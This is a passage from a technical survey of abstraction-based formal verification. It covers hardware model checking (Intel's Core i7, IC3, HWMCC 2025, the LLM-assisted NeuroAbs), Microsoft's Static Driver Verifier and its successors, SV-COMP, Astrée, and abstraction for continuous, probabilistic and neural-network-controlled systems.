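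Using X can lose the relation between signals. If a signal s has the value X, so does "not s", and an AND gate that combines them outputs X even though the real output is always 0. Representing s by a variable v avoids this, because the simulator can simplify "v and not v" to 0. But formulas can grow very large, so Intel's tool can replace any formula above a chosen size with X. If the final result is X, the check is inconclusive and someone has to restore some of the detail.

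### Intel's Core i7

Intel used this method on the execution cluster of the Core i7, the part of each core that carries out microinstructions. These are the small operations into which a processor translates a program's instructions, and the cluster implements more than 2,700 of them. For each one, engineers wrote a formal specification and verified that the circuit produced the specified result for all inputs. Testing can't cover every input, because a single instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2^160 possible inputs.

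Symbolic simulation was enough for most microinstructions, but engineers had to divide multiplication, division and some others into cases or stages. They also had to write an inductive invariant for the control logic by hand. It grew to about 800 parts, largely because the chip saves power by switching off the clocks of idle circuits. The method emphasised human work over automation, and Kaivola and colleagues describe finding invariants as "something of a black art".

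Intel normally relies on coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and run random inputs until most of them have occurred. For this cluster, Intel dropped coverage-driven testing but still ran basic simulations early in the project, some stress tests, and tests of the whole chip. The verification took about 20 person-years, with five to eight people working at a time, which was similar to a testing team or slightly more. Because the design kept changing, the team ran some of the proofs every night and all of them every week.

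Three bugs reached the first manufactured chips, the lowest number for any cluster. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Kaivola and colleagues attribute three of the five missed bugs to incorrect specifications and two to verification work that wasn't finished in time. None resulted from an unsound proof. The clusters do different jobs, so the comparison between them is only suggestive.

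Published industrial successes are also a selected sample, since companies have little reason to write about verification projects that failed. This project had unusual advantages, because Intel had been verifying execution units for years and could reuse code, specifications and working methods. Kaivola and colleagues say that elsewhere formal verification usually only supplements testing, and that people often complain that its results come too late.

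### IC3, one clause at a time

IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, constructs an inductive invariant automatically. Aaron Bradley published it in 2011. It solves many small queries about single steps, whereas bounded model checking solves one large query.

IC3 keeps a sequence of formulas F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on, called frames. F₀ describes the initial states. Each later frame Fᵢ contains every state that the circuit can reach in at most i steps, and usually others. A new frame starts out containing all states, and IC3 shrinks it by adding clauses, which join conditions on single bits with "or". Once it has checked that no initial state is an error, it repeats these steps:

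1. Look for an error state in the newest frame. If there is none, go to step 5.
2. Check whether some state in the previous frame leads to this state in one step.
3. If so, try to exclude that earlier state from its frame first, by applying step 2 to it. If this chain leads back to an initial state, report a real error.
4. If not, write a clause that excludes the state. Drop as many of its conditions as possible, so that it excludes other states too. Every initial state must still satisfy the clause, and so must every state one step after a state that satisfies both the clause and the previous frame. Add the clause to this frame and the earlier ones, then return to the state that remains to be excluded, or to step 1.
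5. Start a new frame. Copy each clause forward from one frame to the next if it still holds after one more step. If two neighbouring frames are now the same, they are an inductive invariant and the circuit is safe.

Suppose the counter has three bits, so it visits 0, 2, 4 and 6 and then returns to 0. The error, 7, is 111 in binary. F₁ starts with all eight values. The only state in F₀ is 0, which leads to 2, so IC3 can exclude 7 from F₁ with the clause "the high bit is 0, or the middle bit is 0, or the low bit is 0". If it drops the first two conditions, the clause becomes "the low bit is 0", which means x is even. This clause also holds one step later, so F₁ and F₂ become the same and the proof is complete.

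IC3 might instead keep only "the high bit is 0", which means x < 4. This clause is true after one step but not after two, since 2 leads to 4. In the next round, IC3 could exclude 7 from F₂ with the clause "x < 6". In the round after that, it finds that 7 is in F₃, that 5, which leads to 7, is in F₂, and that 3, which leads to 5, is in F₁. Only 1 leads to 3, and 1 isn't an initial state, so IC3 can exclude 3 from F₁. This time it can't drop the condition on the low bit, because 2 and 3 differ only in that bit and the counter reaches 2. The shortest possible clause is "the low bit is 0", so IC3 still finds that x is even.

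IC3 easily found evenness without being given it as a predicate, because evenness depends on one bit. The relation y = x + 2 from the earlier hardware example is harder for IC3 to find because it involves many bits of both numbers.

### Predicates without building the model

Bajczi and colleagues note that IC3 handles true-or-false variables efficiently but needs abstraction for integers. One solution is to build clauses from predicates instead of bits. Implicit predicate abstraction avoids computing the whole finite model first, which could take an exponential number of solver queries.

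It describes a run of the finite model as a series of real steps with jumps between them. A jump can connect any two real states that agree on all the predicates. For the integer counter with the predicate "x = 7", one run starts at 0, jumps to 5 and then steps to 7. The jump is allowed because neither 0 nor 5 equals 7, but adding the predicate "x is even" rules it out.

IC3 includes the condition for a jump in each query, so the solver works out only the parts of the finite model that the search needs. If IC3 finds a spurious run to an error, it can get new predicates from interpolants, as in CEGAR. Each new predicate adds a condition on jumps, so the new model allows less behaviour and the clauses already found remain valid. Alessandro Cimatti, Alberto Griggio and colleagues combined IC3 with implicit abstraction in 2014 in a tool called IC3IA. Theta, the tool that Bajczi and colleagues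 describe, instead applies implicit abstraction as a separate step that turns one transition system into another for its other algorithms to check.

### Working with words instead of bits

Engineers write Verilog in terms of words, which are numbers made up of several bits. A comparison such as `count < limit` is one expression in the text, but it becomes many gates when a tool converts the design into a circuit of single bits. In 2005, Himanshu Jain, Daniel Kroening and colleagues proposed applying predicate abstraction directly to the Verilog text, so that `count < limit` can be one predicate.

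Jain and colleagues derived new predicates from weakest preconditions, as software tools do. But all registers in a Verilog design can change on the same clock tick, so the tool has to substitute all their new values at once. If a circuit swaps x and y on each tick, the weakest precondition of "x < y" is "y < x". Substituting one register at a time, as for two successive assignments in C, would give the wrong answer. The solver must also handle numbers that wrap around. To limit the number of solver queries, the researchers divided the predicates into clusters and abstracted each cluster separately. They reported better performance than localization reduction on a set of benchmarks.

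*NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two later approaches. PDR-WLA applies localization reduction at the word level, turning the outputs of adders, multipliers and similar components into free inputs. AVR can replace an operation with an uninterpreted function, which is constrained only to give equal outputs for equal inputs. If a circuit multiplies the same two numbers in two places, AVR can still prove that the results match, whereas free inputs would allow them to differ.

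### The Hardware Model Checking Competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition gives a better picture of failures than industrial papers do, because its organisers publish the number of problems that nobody solved. Eleven teams took part in 2025. Each tool had one hour per problem on a 16-core machine with 120 GB of memory. Preiner, Froleyks and Biere (2025), in *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, give these results:

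| Track | Problems | Best tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, single bits | 330 | rIC3 | 274 |
| Liveness, single bits | 264 | nuXmv | 220 |
| Safety, words without arrays | 330 | rIC3 | 267 |
| Safety, words with arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 |

The tools left 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level problems unsolved. The bit-level safety problems are translations of the word-level problems that have no arrays. On the bit-level safety track, an answer counted only if it came with evidence that a separate program could check. Of the 274 problems rIC3 solved on that track, it proved 175 safe and found real errors in 99.

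These figures don't measure how often the tools succeed on an ordinary circuit. The organisers began with 20,532 word-level safety problems and removed 5,412 that every participating tool had solved within ten seconds. They then chose problems at random from 12 families, with a limit on the number from each.

Word-level abstraction wasn't a clear advantage. AVR solved 233 of the problems without arrays, 34 fewer than rIC3. Yan and colleagues describe the 2024 version of rIC3 as a set of bit-level algorithms running in parallel. Arrays remain the hardest case. AVR solved 200 of 321 array problems in the 2024 edition (HWMCC, 2024), but only 114 of 310 in 2025. The problems changed between the two years, so the drop doesn't mean that AVR got worse.

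Progress on bit-level safety looks gradual. Preiner and colleagues also ran a 2020 version of ABC Superprove, a winner of earlier competitions. It solved 255 of the 330 problems, only 19 fewer than rIC3. It did not produce certificates for its proofs, so it could not have won under the current rules.

### Choosing what to ignore with a language model

The tools in the competition work without an engineer's knowledge of what is being checked. Suppose a processor can add, subtract and compute bitwise AND, and the property concerns only the ADD instruction. Cone of influence reduction keeps the circuits for the other two operations because they are connected to the same output, although an engineer would know that they don't matter.

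NeuroAbs, the system of Yan and colleagues, uses a language model to make this judgement. The model reads the design's specification and a description of what is being checked, then lists the relevant signals. An ordinary program finds the Verilog statements connected with those signals. A second language model rewrites these statements one at a time, putting X in place of the parts that seem irrelevant. In the example, the output would still be the sum for an ADD instruction but would be X for any other instruction.

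The SMT solver Z3 checks each rewritten statement. It treats X as a free choice and verifies that some choice reproduces each behaviour of the original. NeuroAbs discards any rewrite that fails, so the resulting circuit is an over-approximation even if the language model makes mistakes. If a model checker finds a counterexample that depends on an X, NeuroAbs restores the original statement and tries again.

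About 95% of the rewritten statements passed the check, but a statement can pass by being equivalent to the original. When Yan and colleagues removed both the examples and the special instructions from the prompt, the pass rate rose to 96%. But the average number of statements that allowed more behaviour than the original fell from 236 to 4, because the language model was mostly copying the originals.

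The researchers tested NeuroAbs on three processors that use the open RISC-V instruction set and on a small communication circuit. On the problems that the tools could prove, it reduced AVR's average time from 607 to 335 seconds, but rIC3's only from 18.7 to 16.9 seconds. The language model takes 3.7 seconds on average to rewrite one statement, so if these times exclude the rewriting, NeuroAbs would make rIC3 slower overall.

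Harder problems on the two larger processors, Piccolo and Flute, remained unproved. Yan and colleagues ran bounded model checking on each of these problems for about six and a half hours and measured how many steps it covered. NeuroAbs raised the average from 109 to 125 steps on Piccolo and from 129 to 225 on Flute. Flute probably gained more because NeuroAbs could remove more of its design. In the cases they list, the Flute circuits shrank by about three quarters and the Piccolo circuits by less than 10%. NeuroAbs used a small language model from July 2024, so a newer model may let it remove more.

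## Results in software verification

In software, abstraction refinement has been used longest in industry on device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control disks, printers and other hardware. Many drivers run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. *Temporal HAL-API Dependencies as a Gateway to Formal Embedded Software Development* (Bentele, Podelski and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that bugs in such drivers caused 85% of system crashes in Windows XP.

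### Static Driver Verifier at Microsoft

The SLAM project began in early 2000, according to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004). In 2002 Microsoft formed a team in its Windows division to turn the research tool into a product, Static Driver Verifier (SDV). SDV combines the SLAM engine with rules about how a driver may call Windows, such as the spinlock rule, and with a hand-written model of the rest of the operating system. A driver's developer has to supply only the driver's build script.

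*A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that the first version found about one real bug per driver in 30 sample drivers, which Microsoft had already tested well. These bugs mattered beyond the samples because other companies often copy the sample code into their own drivers.

During the development of Windows 7, Microsoft required its own drivers to pass SDV before release. Engineers ran it after all their other tools, and it still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers. Microsoft fixed all of these bugs. The retrospective has no reliable figures for drivers written by other companies.

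It also gives data on speed from an experiment in which SDV checked 100 drivers against 80 rules, a total of 8,000 runs. The drivers had 450,000 lines of code in total, and the largest had about 30,000. The experiment took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine, or roughly 1.8 minutes of one core's time per run. SDV stopped any run that lasted more than 20 minutes, and over 97% of the runs ended with a proof or an error.

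Driver rules suit predicate abstraction because most of them concern the order of function calls. To check such a rule, SLAM has to follow the program's branches accurately but needs only a few predicates about its data. The retrospective lists three limits:

- SLAM gives useful results on programs with tens of thousands of lines, but can't handle hundreds of thousands.
- In practice, it can't prove properties that depend on invariants of heap data structures, such as the linked lists that a program builds while it runs.
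- It handles only sequential code, so it misses errors that occur when two threads interfere with each other. Other researchers extended it to concurrent programs with a limited number of switches between threads.

### What the SLAM2 study measured

The best data on SLAM's accuracy come from the 2010 study in which Ball and colleagues introduced SLAM2. They tested it on 69 drivers written for the Windows Driver Model (WDM), an older and lower-level interface. A check is one driver tested against one rule. The table compares SLAM2, released in SDV 2.0, with the original engine, SLAM1. They ran SLAM1 both in the older SDV 1.6 and with the newer rules and environment model.

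| | SDV 1.6 with SLAM1 | SDV 2.0 with SLAM1 | SDV 2.0 with SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 68 | 83 | 83 |
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Checks without a result | 285 (6%) | 123 (2.1%) | 187 (3.3%) |
| Defects reported | 157 | 564 | 512 |
| False defects | 31 (19.7%) | 51 (9.0%) | 2 (0.4%) |

The study's main claim is that false alarms fell from 25.7% to under 4%. The first figure adds 6% of all checks to 19.7% of reported defects, and the second adds 3.3% of all checks to 0.4% of reported defects. These percentages have different denominators, so adding them doesn't give a meaningful rate. As a share of all checks, the two kinds of failure together fell from 6.7% (316 of 4,692) to 3.3% (189 of 5,727). The rate therefore fell by about half, compared with about 85% if calculated from the study's figures.

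The new engine also accounts for only part of the reported improvement. Running SLAM1 with the newer rules already lowers the same sum to 11.2%, which is about two thirds of the total reduction. Ball and colleagues attribute most of the drop in checks without a result to better rules and a better environment model. SLAM2 contributed to these improvements by exposing some of the faults that they corrected.

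SLAM2's clearest success was reducing false defects from SLAM1's 51 to 2 on the same checks. But according to a breakdown of the changes, only 5 of SLAM1's false defects became proofs, while 47 became checks without a result (a total of 52, one more than in the main table). A developer wastes less time on a missing result than on a false bug report, but still doesn't know whether the driver follows the rule.

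SLAM2 left more checks without a result than SLAM1 under the same rules, largely because it ran out of time or memory on 64 checks that SLAM1 had passed. Ball and colleagues have strong evidence that SLAM1 had passed them by wrongly excluding possible behaviour, so its lower number of checks without a result isn't an advantage.

Many of the checks were also easy. SDV settled 2,477 of them, or 43%, before the refinement loop began, because an analysis of which functions call which showed that the driver could never reach the error. The loop gave a definite answer in 94% of the remaining 3,250 checks. The test suite included drivers with deliberately inserted bugs, so the number of defects is weak evidence of how common bugs are in ordinary drivers.

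According to the 2011 retrospective, 90% of the defects that SDV 2.0 reported in WDM drivers were real, whereas the study's figures imply 99.6%. Neither source explains the difference. The inserted bugs may have contributed, since they are certain to be real defects.

Results were better on drivers written for the Kernel-Mode Driver Framework, a newer, higher-level interface, and these drivers are much smaller. In 5,202 checks of 51 drivers, SLAM2 reported 271 defects, none of them false, and left two checks without a result. SLAM1 had the same totals with the newer rules. In SDV 1.6, a quarter of the defects SLAM1 reported on these drivers had been false, so the whole improvement here came from changes outside the engine.

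Ball and colleagues also compared SLAM2 with Yogi, another Microsoft engine, which refines its abstraction using generated tests. On the WDM drivers, SLAM2 reported 2 false defects and missed 2 real ones that Yogi found. Yogi reported 18 false defects and missed 18 real ones that SLAM2 found. Where the two engines agreed, SLAM2 was about twice as fast at finding proofs and almost six times as fast at finding defects.

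However, the engines often failed on different checks. SLAM2 gave no result on 194 checks, but Yogi passed 96 of these and found real defects in another 2. If Yogi's passes were correct, running both engines would have halved the number of checks without a result.

### Corral replaces SLAM

Microsoft replaced SLAM with Corral, which mainly performs a bounded search, in the version of SDV for Windows 8.1. Lal and Qadeer (2014), in *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral*, tested both engines on 59 drivers that the SDV team considered among the hardest it had encountered. Of the 5,166 checks that took a non-trivial amount of time, 1,033 involved a known defect. The table also includes an early version of Corral without the improvements described in the paper.

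| | SLAM | Early Corral | Corral in SDV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects missed | 181 | 110 | 23 |
| False defects | 10 | at least 108 | 7 |
| Checks without a result | 430 | 203 | 209 |

On the checks where SLAM and the final version of Corral gave the same definite answer, Corral was 1.8 times as fast. It also found 158 more real defects. SLAM had run out of time on 65 of these and missed another 88 because it assumed that pointers from outside the driver always refer to different objects. In one case, a field in the driver's data was supposed to point back to the device itself, but SLAM assumed that it pointed elsewhere and so did not detect that the driver deleted the device.

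Corral is an SMT-based tool that explores each loop up to a set number of iterations. Like SLAM, it can return a proof or an error. If it reaches the limit without either, it reports "no bugs found", though an error could still occur after more iterations. Lal and Qadeer accept this because they consider a genuine error trace the most important result SDV can give.

Choosing the limit on loop iterations was difficult. Drivers often fill a table of 28 function pointers in a loop, and a search limited to three iterations never reaches the code after the loop. But a limit of 50 for every loop made the search too slow. Corral therefore estimates the minimum number of iterations needed to leave each loop and raises that loop's limit to match. If a loop needs more than 50 iterations, Corral gives arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes and continues after it.

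This last step is a small over-approximation inside a bounded search, so it can cause false alarms, although Lal and Qadeer saw none. It revealed 10 defects, all in cases where SLAM had timed out. With neither technique for loops, Corral would have missed 109 defects instead of 23.

Most of the early version's false defects came from the way it represented C. It treated all numbers as mathematical integers and gave bitwise operations no fixed meaning, but drivers often use the individual bits of a number as flags. Representing every number exactly, as 32 bits, was too slow, and on a smaller set of 616 checks it increased the number of checks without a result from 18 to 181. Lal and Qadeer instead found the variables used as flags and represented only those as bits. They also corrected errors in how Corral divided up memory. Neither change affected the search algorithm, but without either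 one the final version would have reported at least 65 false defects.

### The end of Static Driver Verifier

SDV's approach proved hard to extend to properties about memory corruption and to new classes of drivers that did not yet have an environment model (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020, *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier*).

Microsoft no longer supports SDV. According to Microsoft's *Static Driver Verifier* page, the driver development kit for Windows 24H2 doesn't include it, but a kit released in October 2023 does. Its replacement, CodeQL, stores a program's code as a database that developers can search for particular patterns and behaviours, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the driver is correct.

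Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* gives mainly practical reasons for replacing SDV with CodeQL. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver projects, a dedicated team at GitHub maintains it, and developers can write their own queries. Certification of drivers for Windows Server used to require results from SDV, from an older analysis tool, or from both, but now requires only results from CodeQL. Microsoft admits that CodeQL can't yet match SDV's rules or ease of use.

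Few of the developers who replied to Microsoft on a forum for driver writers regretted the loss of SDV. One wrote that it had become very difficult to run, and another that it found fewer and fewer useful things. A third said years of neglect had made a decent set of tools barely usable. These are only a handful of opinions, but they suggest that the tool declined because it was poorly maintained rather than because someone had found a flaw in the theory.

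According to Bentele and colleagues, software model checking is not yet part of mainstream development. They count device drivers among its successes, helped by Microsoft's ability to write rules once and apply them to many companies' drivers. Developers of embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices, have to write new rules for each interface between their software and its hardware.

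Bentele and colleagues give an example of an error such rules could prevent. The Trezor, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys, crashed during a software update if the user's last action was entering a wrong PIN. In that case, the update code called a waiting routine that checks the USB port, but the device had not yet initialized USB. A rule requiring initialization before any use of the port would prevent the error, and a model checker could check it on every path.

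### Linux drivers

Linux drivers need similar rules, but the kernel's developers often change its internal interfaces, so the rules and environment models need frequent revision. BLAST, which introduced lazy abstraction, was an early tool for checking both Linux and Windows drivers. The Linux Driver Verification project, at the Institute for System Programming in Moscow, later built a system around BLAST that could check many drivers automatically. The project then added CPAchecker, a successor to BLAST from Dirk Beyer's group.

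Kernel developers have confirmed more than a hundred bugs that the project found. The method therefore finds errors in code that people use, but the bug count doesn't measure how many drivers the tools could prove correct. Unlike Microsoft with Windows 7, the Linux community has not required drivers to pass such a check before accepting them.

CPAchecker can use predicate abstraction, including the large-block encoding described earlier, or other analyses such as tracking the exact values of variables, and it can combine them. This helps because a driver that is hard for one analysis may be easy for another, as the comparison of SLAM2 and Yogi showed.

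### The Software Verification Competition

The annual Software Verification Competition, SV-COMP, compares tools on a much wider range of programs. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the latest edition, which ran 61 verifiers for C on 36,402 tasks. Each task pairs a program with one of six properties, such as memory safety, termination or the absence of integer overflow. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per task. Several categories consist of Linux drivers, and another contains 836 tasks based on a security module from Intel.

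The scoring strongly discourages guessing:

| Answer | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program satisfies the property | +2 | −32 |
| The program violates the property | +1 | −16 |

A guess at either answer gains points on average only if it is right more than 16 times out of 17. "Unknown" scores zero. In many categories, the tool must also supply evidence, called a witness, that a separate program can confirm. However, the competition doesn't require confirmed evidence for a claim that a program is correct if the claim is about memory safety or the program uses arrays, floating-point numbers or the heap.

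The overall ranking also rewards breadth, because the organisers adjust for the size of each category. A tool can therefore win overall without solving the most tasks. Suppose one category has 1,000 tasks and another has 100. A tool that scores 1,000 points in the large category and none in the small one gets a combined score of 550. A tool that scores 500 and 100 gets 825, although its points add up to only 600.

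Ultimate Automizer, the tool based on trace abstraction, won the overall ranking in 2026 for the fourth year in a row, according to Ultimate's *Awards* page. Like many CEGAR tools, it gets its predicates from interpolants.

In the SV-COMP (2026) results, a different tool, CPAchecker, came first for plain safety properties, where the task is to prove that a program never reaches an error. ESBMC-kind and Symbiotic followed. Symbiotic won the memory safety category, ahead of CPAchecker and Automizer.

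Predicate abstraction is one of several methods behind these results. Symbiotic relies mainly on symbolic execution, which runs the program along one path at a time with formulas in place of input values. ESBMC-kind combines bounded model checking with k-induction. A proof by k-induction shows that the property holds in the first k states of every run, and that whenever it holds in k successive states, it also holds in the next. Ordinary induction is the case where k is 1.

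k-induction alone cannot prove "x ≠ 7" for the counter from earlier sections. With k = 3, the proof would have to rule out the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7, but it can't, because the first three values satisfy the property and each step adds 2. A larger k doesn't help, because the sequence can start at a lower odd number. The proof succeeds immediately if another analysis shows that x is even. Tools therefore often combine k-induction with a method that finds invariants.

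The competition is a good test of tools under equal conditions, but a weaker guide to how they would perform on a company's own code. The tasks are public, so teams can run their tools on them and fix problems before the final evaluation. Lal and Qadeer noticed in 2014 that many bounded tools in the competition stopped after 10 loop iterations, perhaps because that was enough for every loop in the benchmarks at the time. Most of their own driver programs had loops that ran for more than 10 iterations.

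### Astrée and flight-control software

The best-known success of abstract interpretation, the main rival approach, is Astrée, a tool that Patrick Cousot's group in Paris began developing in 2001. In 2003 it analysed the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a C program of 132,000 lines, more than four times the size of the largest driver in SDV's 8,000-run experiment. In 1 hour and 20 minutes, Astrée proved that the program had no run-time errors, such as division by zero or out-of-bounds array access, and raised no false alarms.

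Astrée achieved this by specializing in one kind of program. Flight-control software repeats a fixed cycle of reading sensors, computing and sending commands. It doesn't use recursion or allocate memory while it runs, so Astrée's designers could avoid the heap structures that were difficult for SLAM. They could also study the calculations typical of such software and design descriptions to suit them.

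Digital filters, which smooth sensor readings, are an example. A filter might compute each output as 1.5 times the previous output, minus 0.7 times the one before that, plus the new reading. If the readings are bounded, the outputs are too, but interval analysis can't prove it. If both previous outputs lie between −M and M, the calculated interval for the next one extends to 2.2M plus the reading. The interval therefore grows on every cycle, and widening eventually pushes its bounds to infinity.

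The calculation loses the relation between the two previous outputs. Astrée keeps this relation by treating the outputs as the coordinates of a point and enclosing all the possible points in an ellipse. If the ellipse has the right shape and size, the next point always stays inside it, which bounds the output. Astrée also allows for the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic, so the bound holds for the program as the computer runs it.

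Astrée has no automatic refinement loop, so its developers had to investigate false alarms themselves and sometimes invent a new kind of description, such as the ellipse. This took expert work, but the new descriptions could be reused on other programs of the same family. Astrée later analysed software for the Airbus A380.

SLAM checked whether drivers followed rules specific to Windows, while Astrée checked for operations that are errors in any C program. Astrée therefore needed no rules about the aircraft, but its proof didn't establish that the software would fly the aircraft correctly. Because the tools checked different properties, their records don't show which approach is better in general.

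## Continuous, random and learned systems

Circuits and programs change in separate steps, but a physical system changes continuously. Predicates can still divide its states into finitely many groups. The verification tool then has to work out which groups the system can reach.

### Cutting a continuous space into regions

Suppose an upper water tank drains into a lower one, which drains away. Each tank drains at a rate equal to its depth, so the upper depth x and the lower depth y follow dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = x − y. The upper tank starts at depth 2 and the lower one starts empty. The error is y > 1, when the lower tank overflows. This never happens, because y peaks at 2/e, or about 0.74. We could find this peak by solving the equations, but most systems have no closed-form solution, so we want a proof that doesn't need one.

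Each predicate cuts the plane of possible depths in two. The model includes a step from one region to a neighbouring one if the motion crosses their shared border anywhere. With the single predicate "y ≤ 1", the model raises a false alarm, because the water would rise past y = 1 if the upper tank still had depth 2 when y reached 1.

Adding predicates such as "x ≤ 1.5" and "y ≤ 0.5" divides the plane into a grid, and no such grid, however fine, removes this false alarm. In the column of cells just left of x = 2, every horizontal border up to y = 1 has points where x is greater than y, so y is rising there. The model therefore contains a path that goes up the column cell by cell to an overflow, although the real upper tank would be emptying throughout.

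Adding the predicate "x + y ≤ 2" solves the problem with two predicates in total, though no grid can solve it. The total amount of water changes at the rate −y, so it never increases and the predicate stays true. If y reached 1, x would be at most 1, so the water level in the lower tank couldn't rise any further.

A hybrid system combines continuous motion with sudden changes of mode, such as a thermostat switching a heater on or off. Each mode has its own equations, and an abstract state records the mode and the truth values of the predicates. In 2006, Rajeev Alur, Thao Dang and Franjo Ivančić published a method for hybrid systems whose equations and predicates are linear. Their tool starts from the region covered by one abstract state and, for each short interval of time, builds a polyhedron (a flat-sided body) around the states reachable in that interval. It then adds a step from the starting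 region to every region the polyhedra touch. The polyhedra contain all the real motion, so the model is an over-approximation. In a second paper that year, they used spurious counterexamples to find new predicates automatically.

The number of regions grows quickly with the number of variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten intervals gives 100 cells for the two tanks, a million for a system with six variables, and 10^12 for a drone with twelve (its position, its orientation and their rates of change). Predicates that aren't tied to a grid can give far fewer regions. Twenty straight cuts produce at most 211 regions in a plane, but up to 60,460 in six dimensions and 2^20 in twenty, where every combination of truth values can occur. Computing the polyhedra also becomes harder as the dimension rises.

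### Bounds on the chance of failure

Many systems can fail, but only rarely. For these systems, a model that records only which steps are possible will correctly show that an error is reachable, but that is of little use unless we also know how likely the error is.

A Markov decision process is a transition system with choices and probabilities. Each state has a set of available actions, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A rule for choosing actions is called a strategy or policy. The probability of failure depends on the strategy, so we ask for the lowest and highest probabilities over all strategies.

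Interval abstraction groups the states as before and gives each abstract step two probabilities, the smallest and the largest that the step has among the real states in the group.

Take a robot that delivers a parcel. It drives faster on a full battery, which makes it more likely both to finish and to break down in any given minute:

| Battery | Delivers the parcel | Breaks down | Carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
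| Full | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.57 |
| Low | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 |

If we ignore the battery, the model has three states: "driving", "delivered" and "broken". Each minute, it moves from "driving" to "broken" with a probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and from "driving" to "delivered" with a probability between 0.20 and 0.40.

If the robot breaks down with probability f and delivers with probability d each minute, its chance of breaking down before it delivers is f/(f + d), because the minutes when it does neither only delay the outcome. Given the intervals for f and d, the real chance must lie between 0.01/0.41, or 2.4%, and 0.03/0.23, or 13.0%.

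The real range is narrower. A robot that always had a full battery would break down 7.0% of the time, and one that always had a low battery 4.8%. The interval model gives a wider range because it can combine the breakdown rate of a full battery with the delivery rate of a low one. Cartesian abstraction loses precision in the same way when it treats related predicates separately.

Refinement narrows the gap between the bounds by splitting "driving" into "driving, full" and "driving, low". Suppose the battery starts full and can't recharge on the way. The only thing left open in the new model is when the battery runs low. If it never runs low, the chance of a breakdown is 7.0%. If it runs low after the first minute, the chance is 0.03 + 0.57 × 0.048, or 5.7%. The gap falls from 10.6 percentage points to 1.3.

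### Two kinds of choice

The robot in this example had no decisions to make. If it does, the abstract model contains two kinds of choice: which action the robot takes, and which real state in the group it is in. Suppose a group contains two real states, A and B, and the robot can cross a road carefully or hastily. The chances of failure are:

| Real state | Careful | Hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% |
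| B | 2% | 30% |

A model that treats the choice of action and the choice of real state alike gives only one range for the robot's chance of failure, from 1% to 30%. Game-based abstraction assigns the two choices to different players. If the robot acts as safely as possible, its chance of failure is between 1% and 2%, depending on the state. If it acts as dangerously as possible, the chance is between 20% and 30%. A good strategy therefore keeps the risk to 2% or less, which the single range doesn't show.

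*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes a refinement loop based on such games. Storm first groups the states according to the property, builds the game directly from the system's description, and computes the bounds. If the bounds are too far apart, it splits some groups and repeats. A tool can decide where to split by comparing the strategies that produced the two bounds. *MeGARA* (2014) applies game-based abstraction to systems with random delays. It uses the fact that the bounds can differ only if these strategies differ in at least one abstract state.

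Sound bounds can still be too wide to be useful. In one example from *Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (2011), the game bounds the highest probability of reaching the goal only between 0.01 and 1, and the lowest between 0 and 1. Refinement can also keep unrolling a loop instead of finding its invariant, as it does for ordinary programs. PASS, a tool that combines predicate abstraction with games, unrolled a loop 100 times in another example for this reason. Interval analysis gave good bounds on a similar program with random choices, though the paper notes that it is easy to find examples where predicate abstraction succeeds and intervals fail.

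### Predicate abstraction of a neural policy

So far, the strategy has been unknown or arbitrary. In a learned system, a neural network often determines the actions. Its layers of neurons take the current state as a list of numbers and calculate a score for each action, and the system takes the action with the highest score. In the most common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds up the results, and applies a function called ReLU, which outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

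Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, built a finite model of a system that a neural network controls. As in ordinary predicate abstraction, the solver looks for a real state in abstract state A from which some action leads into abstract state B. But the model includes a step from A to B only if the network gives that action the highest score in that state. This condition adds every neuron to the query, each with two cases, depending on whether its sum is positive.

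For example, let x and y be integers from 0 to 5, and let the predicate be "x ≥ y". One action subtracts 1 from x when x ≥ y, and the other waits. Without the network, the model has a step from "x ≥ y" to "x < y", because the system can go from x = y = 1 to x = 0. Suppose the network scores subtraction as ReLU(x − y) and waiting as 0.5. The system then subtracts only when x > y, which leaves x ≥ y. The query has no solution, so the model no longer includes that step.

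A general SMT solver was too slow for these queries, so Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, a solver designed for ReLU networks. Marabou treats the variables as real numbers, and if it finds no solution, the tool can omit the step at once. In the example, however, Marabou could return x = 1.7 and y = 1, for which the network subtracts and x falls below y. Since x has to be an integer, the tool tries again with x ≤ 1 and then with x ≥ 2. It keeps splitting this way until it finds an integer solution or rules out every case.

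The benchmarks were small planning problems: driving a car round a racetrack, stacking six or eight blocks, solving the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle) and moving packages across a bridge with a weight limit. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Each predicate compared one variable with a constant, and the researchers supplied the predicates by hand.

With suitable predicates, the method proved the block-stacking policies safe from every start state, and the 8-puzzle policies safe from 4,839 of 4,900 abstract start states. On the racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every real state, and by then the model was no longer an abstraction. Listing all reachable states took less than a second on the racetrack but ran out of memory on every other problem. Bounded model checking needs a copy of the network for each step. In 12 hours on the six-block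 problem, it covered six steps with the smallest network and four with the largest.

Including the network sometimes made verification faster, even though each query was harder. A policy takes only one action in each state, so the system reaches fewer states than it would if every action were allowed.

### Finding the policy's predicates automatically

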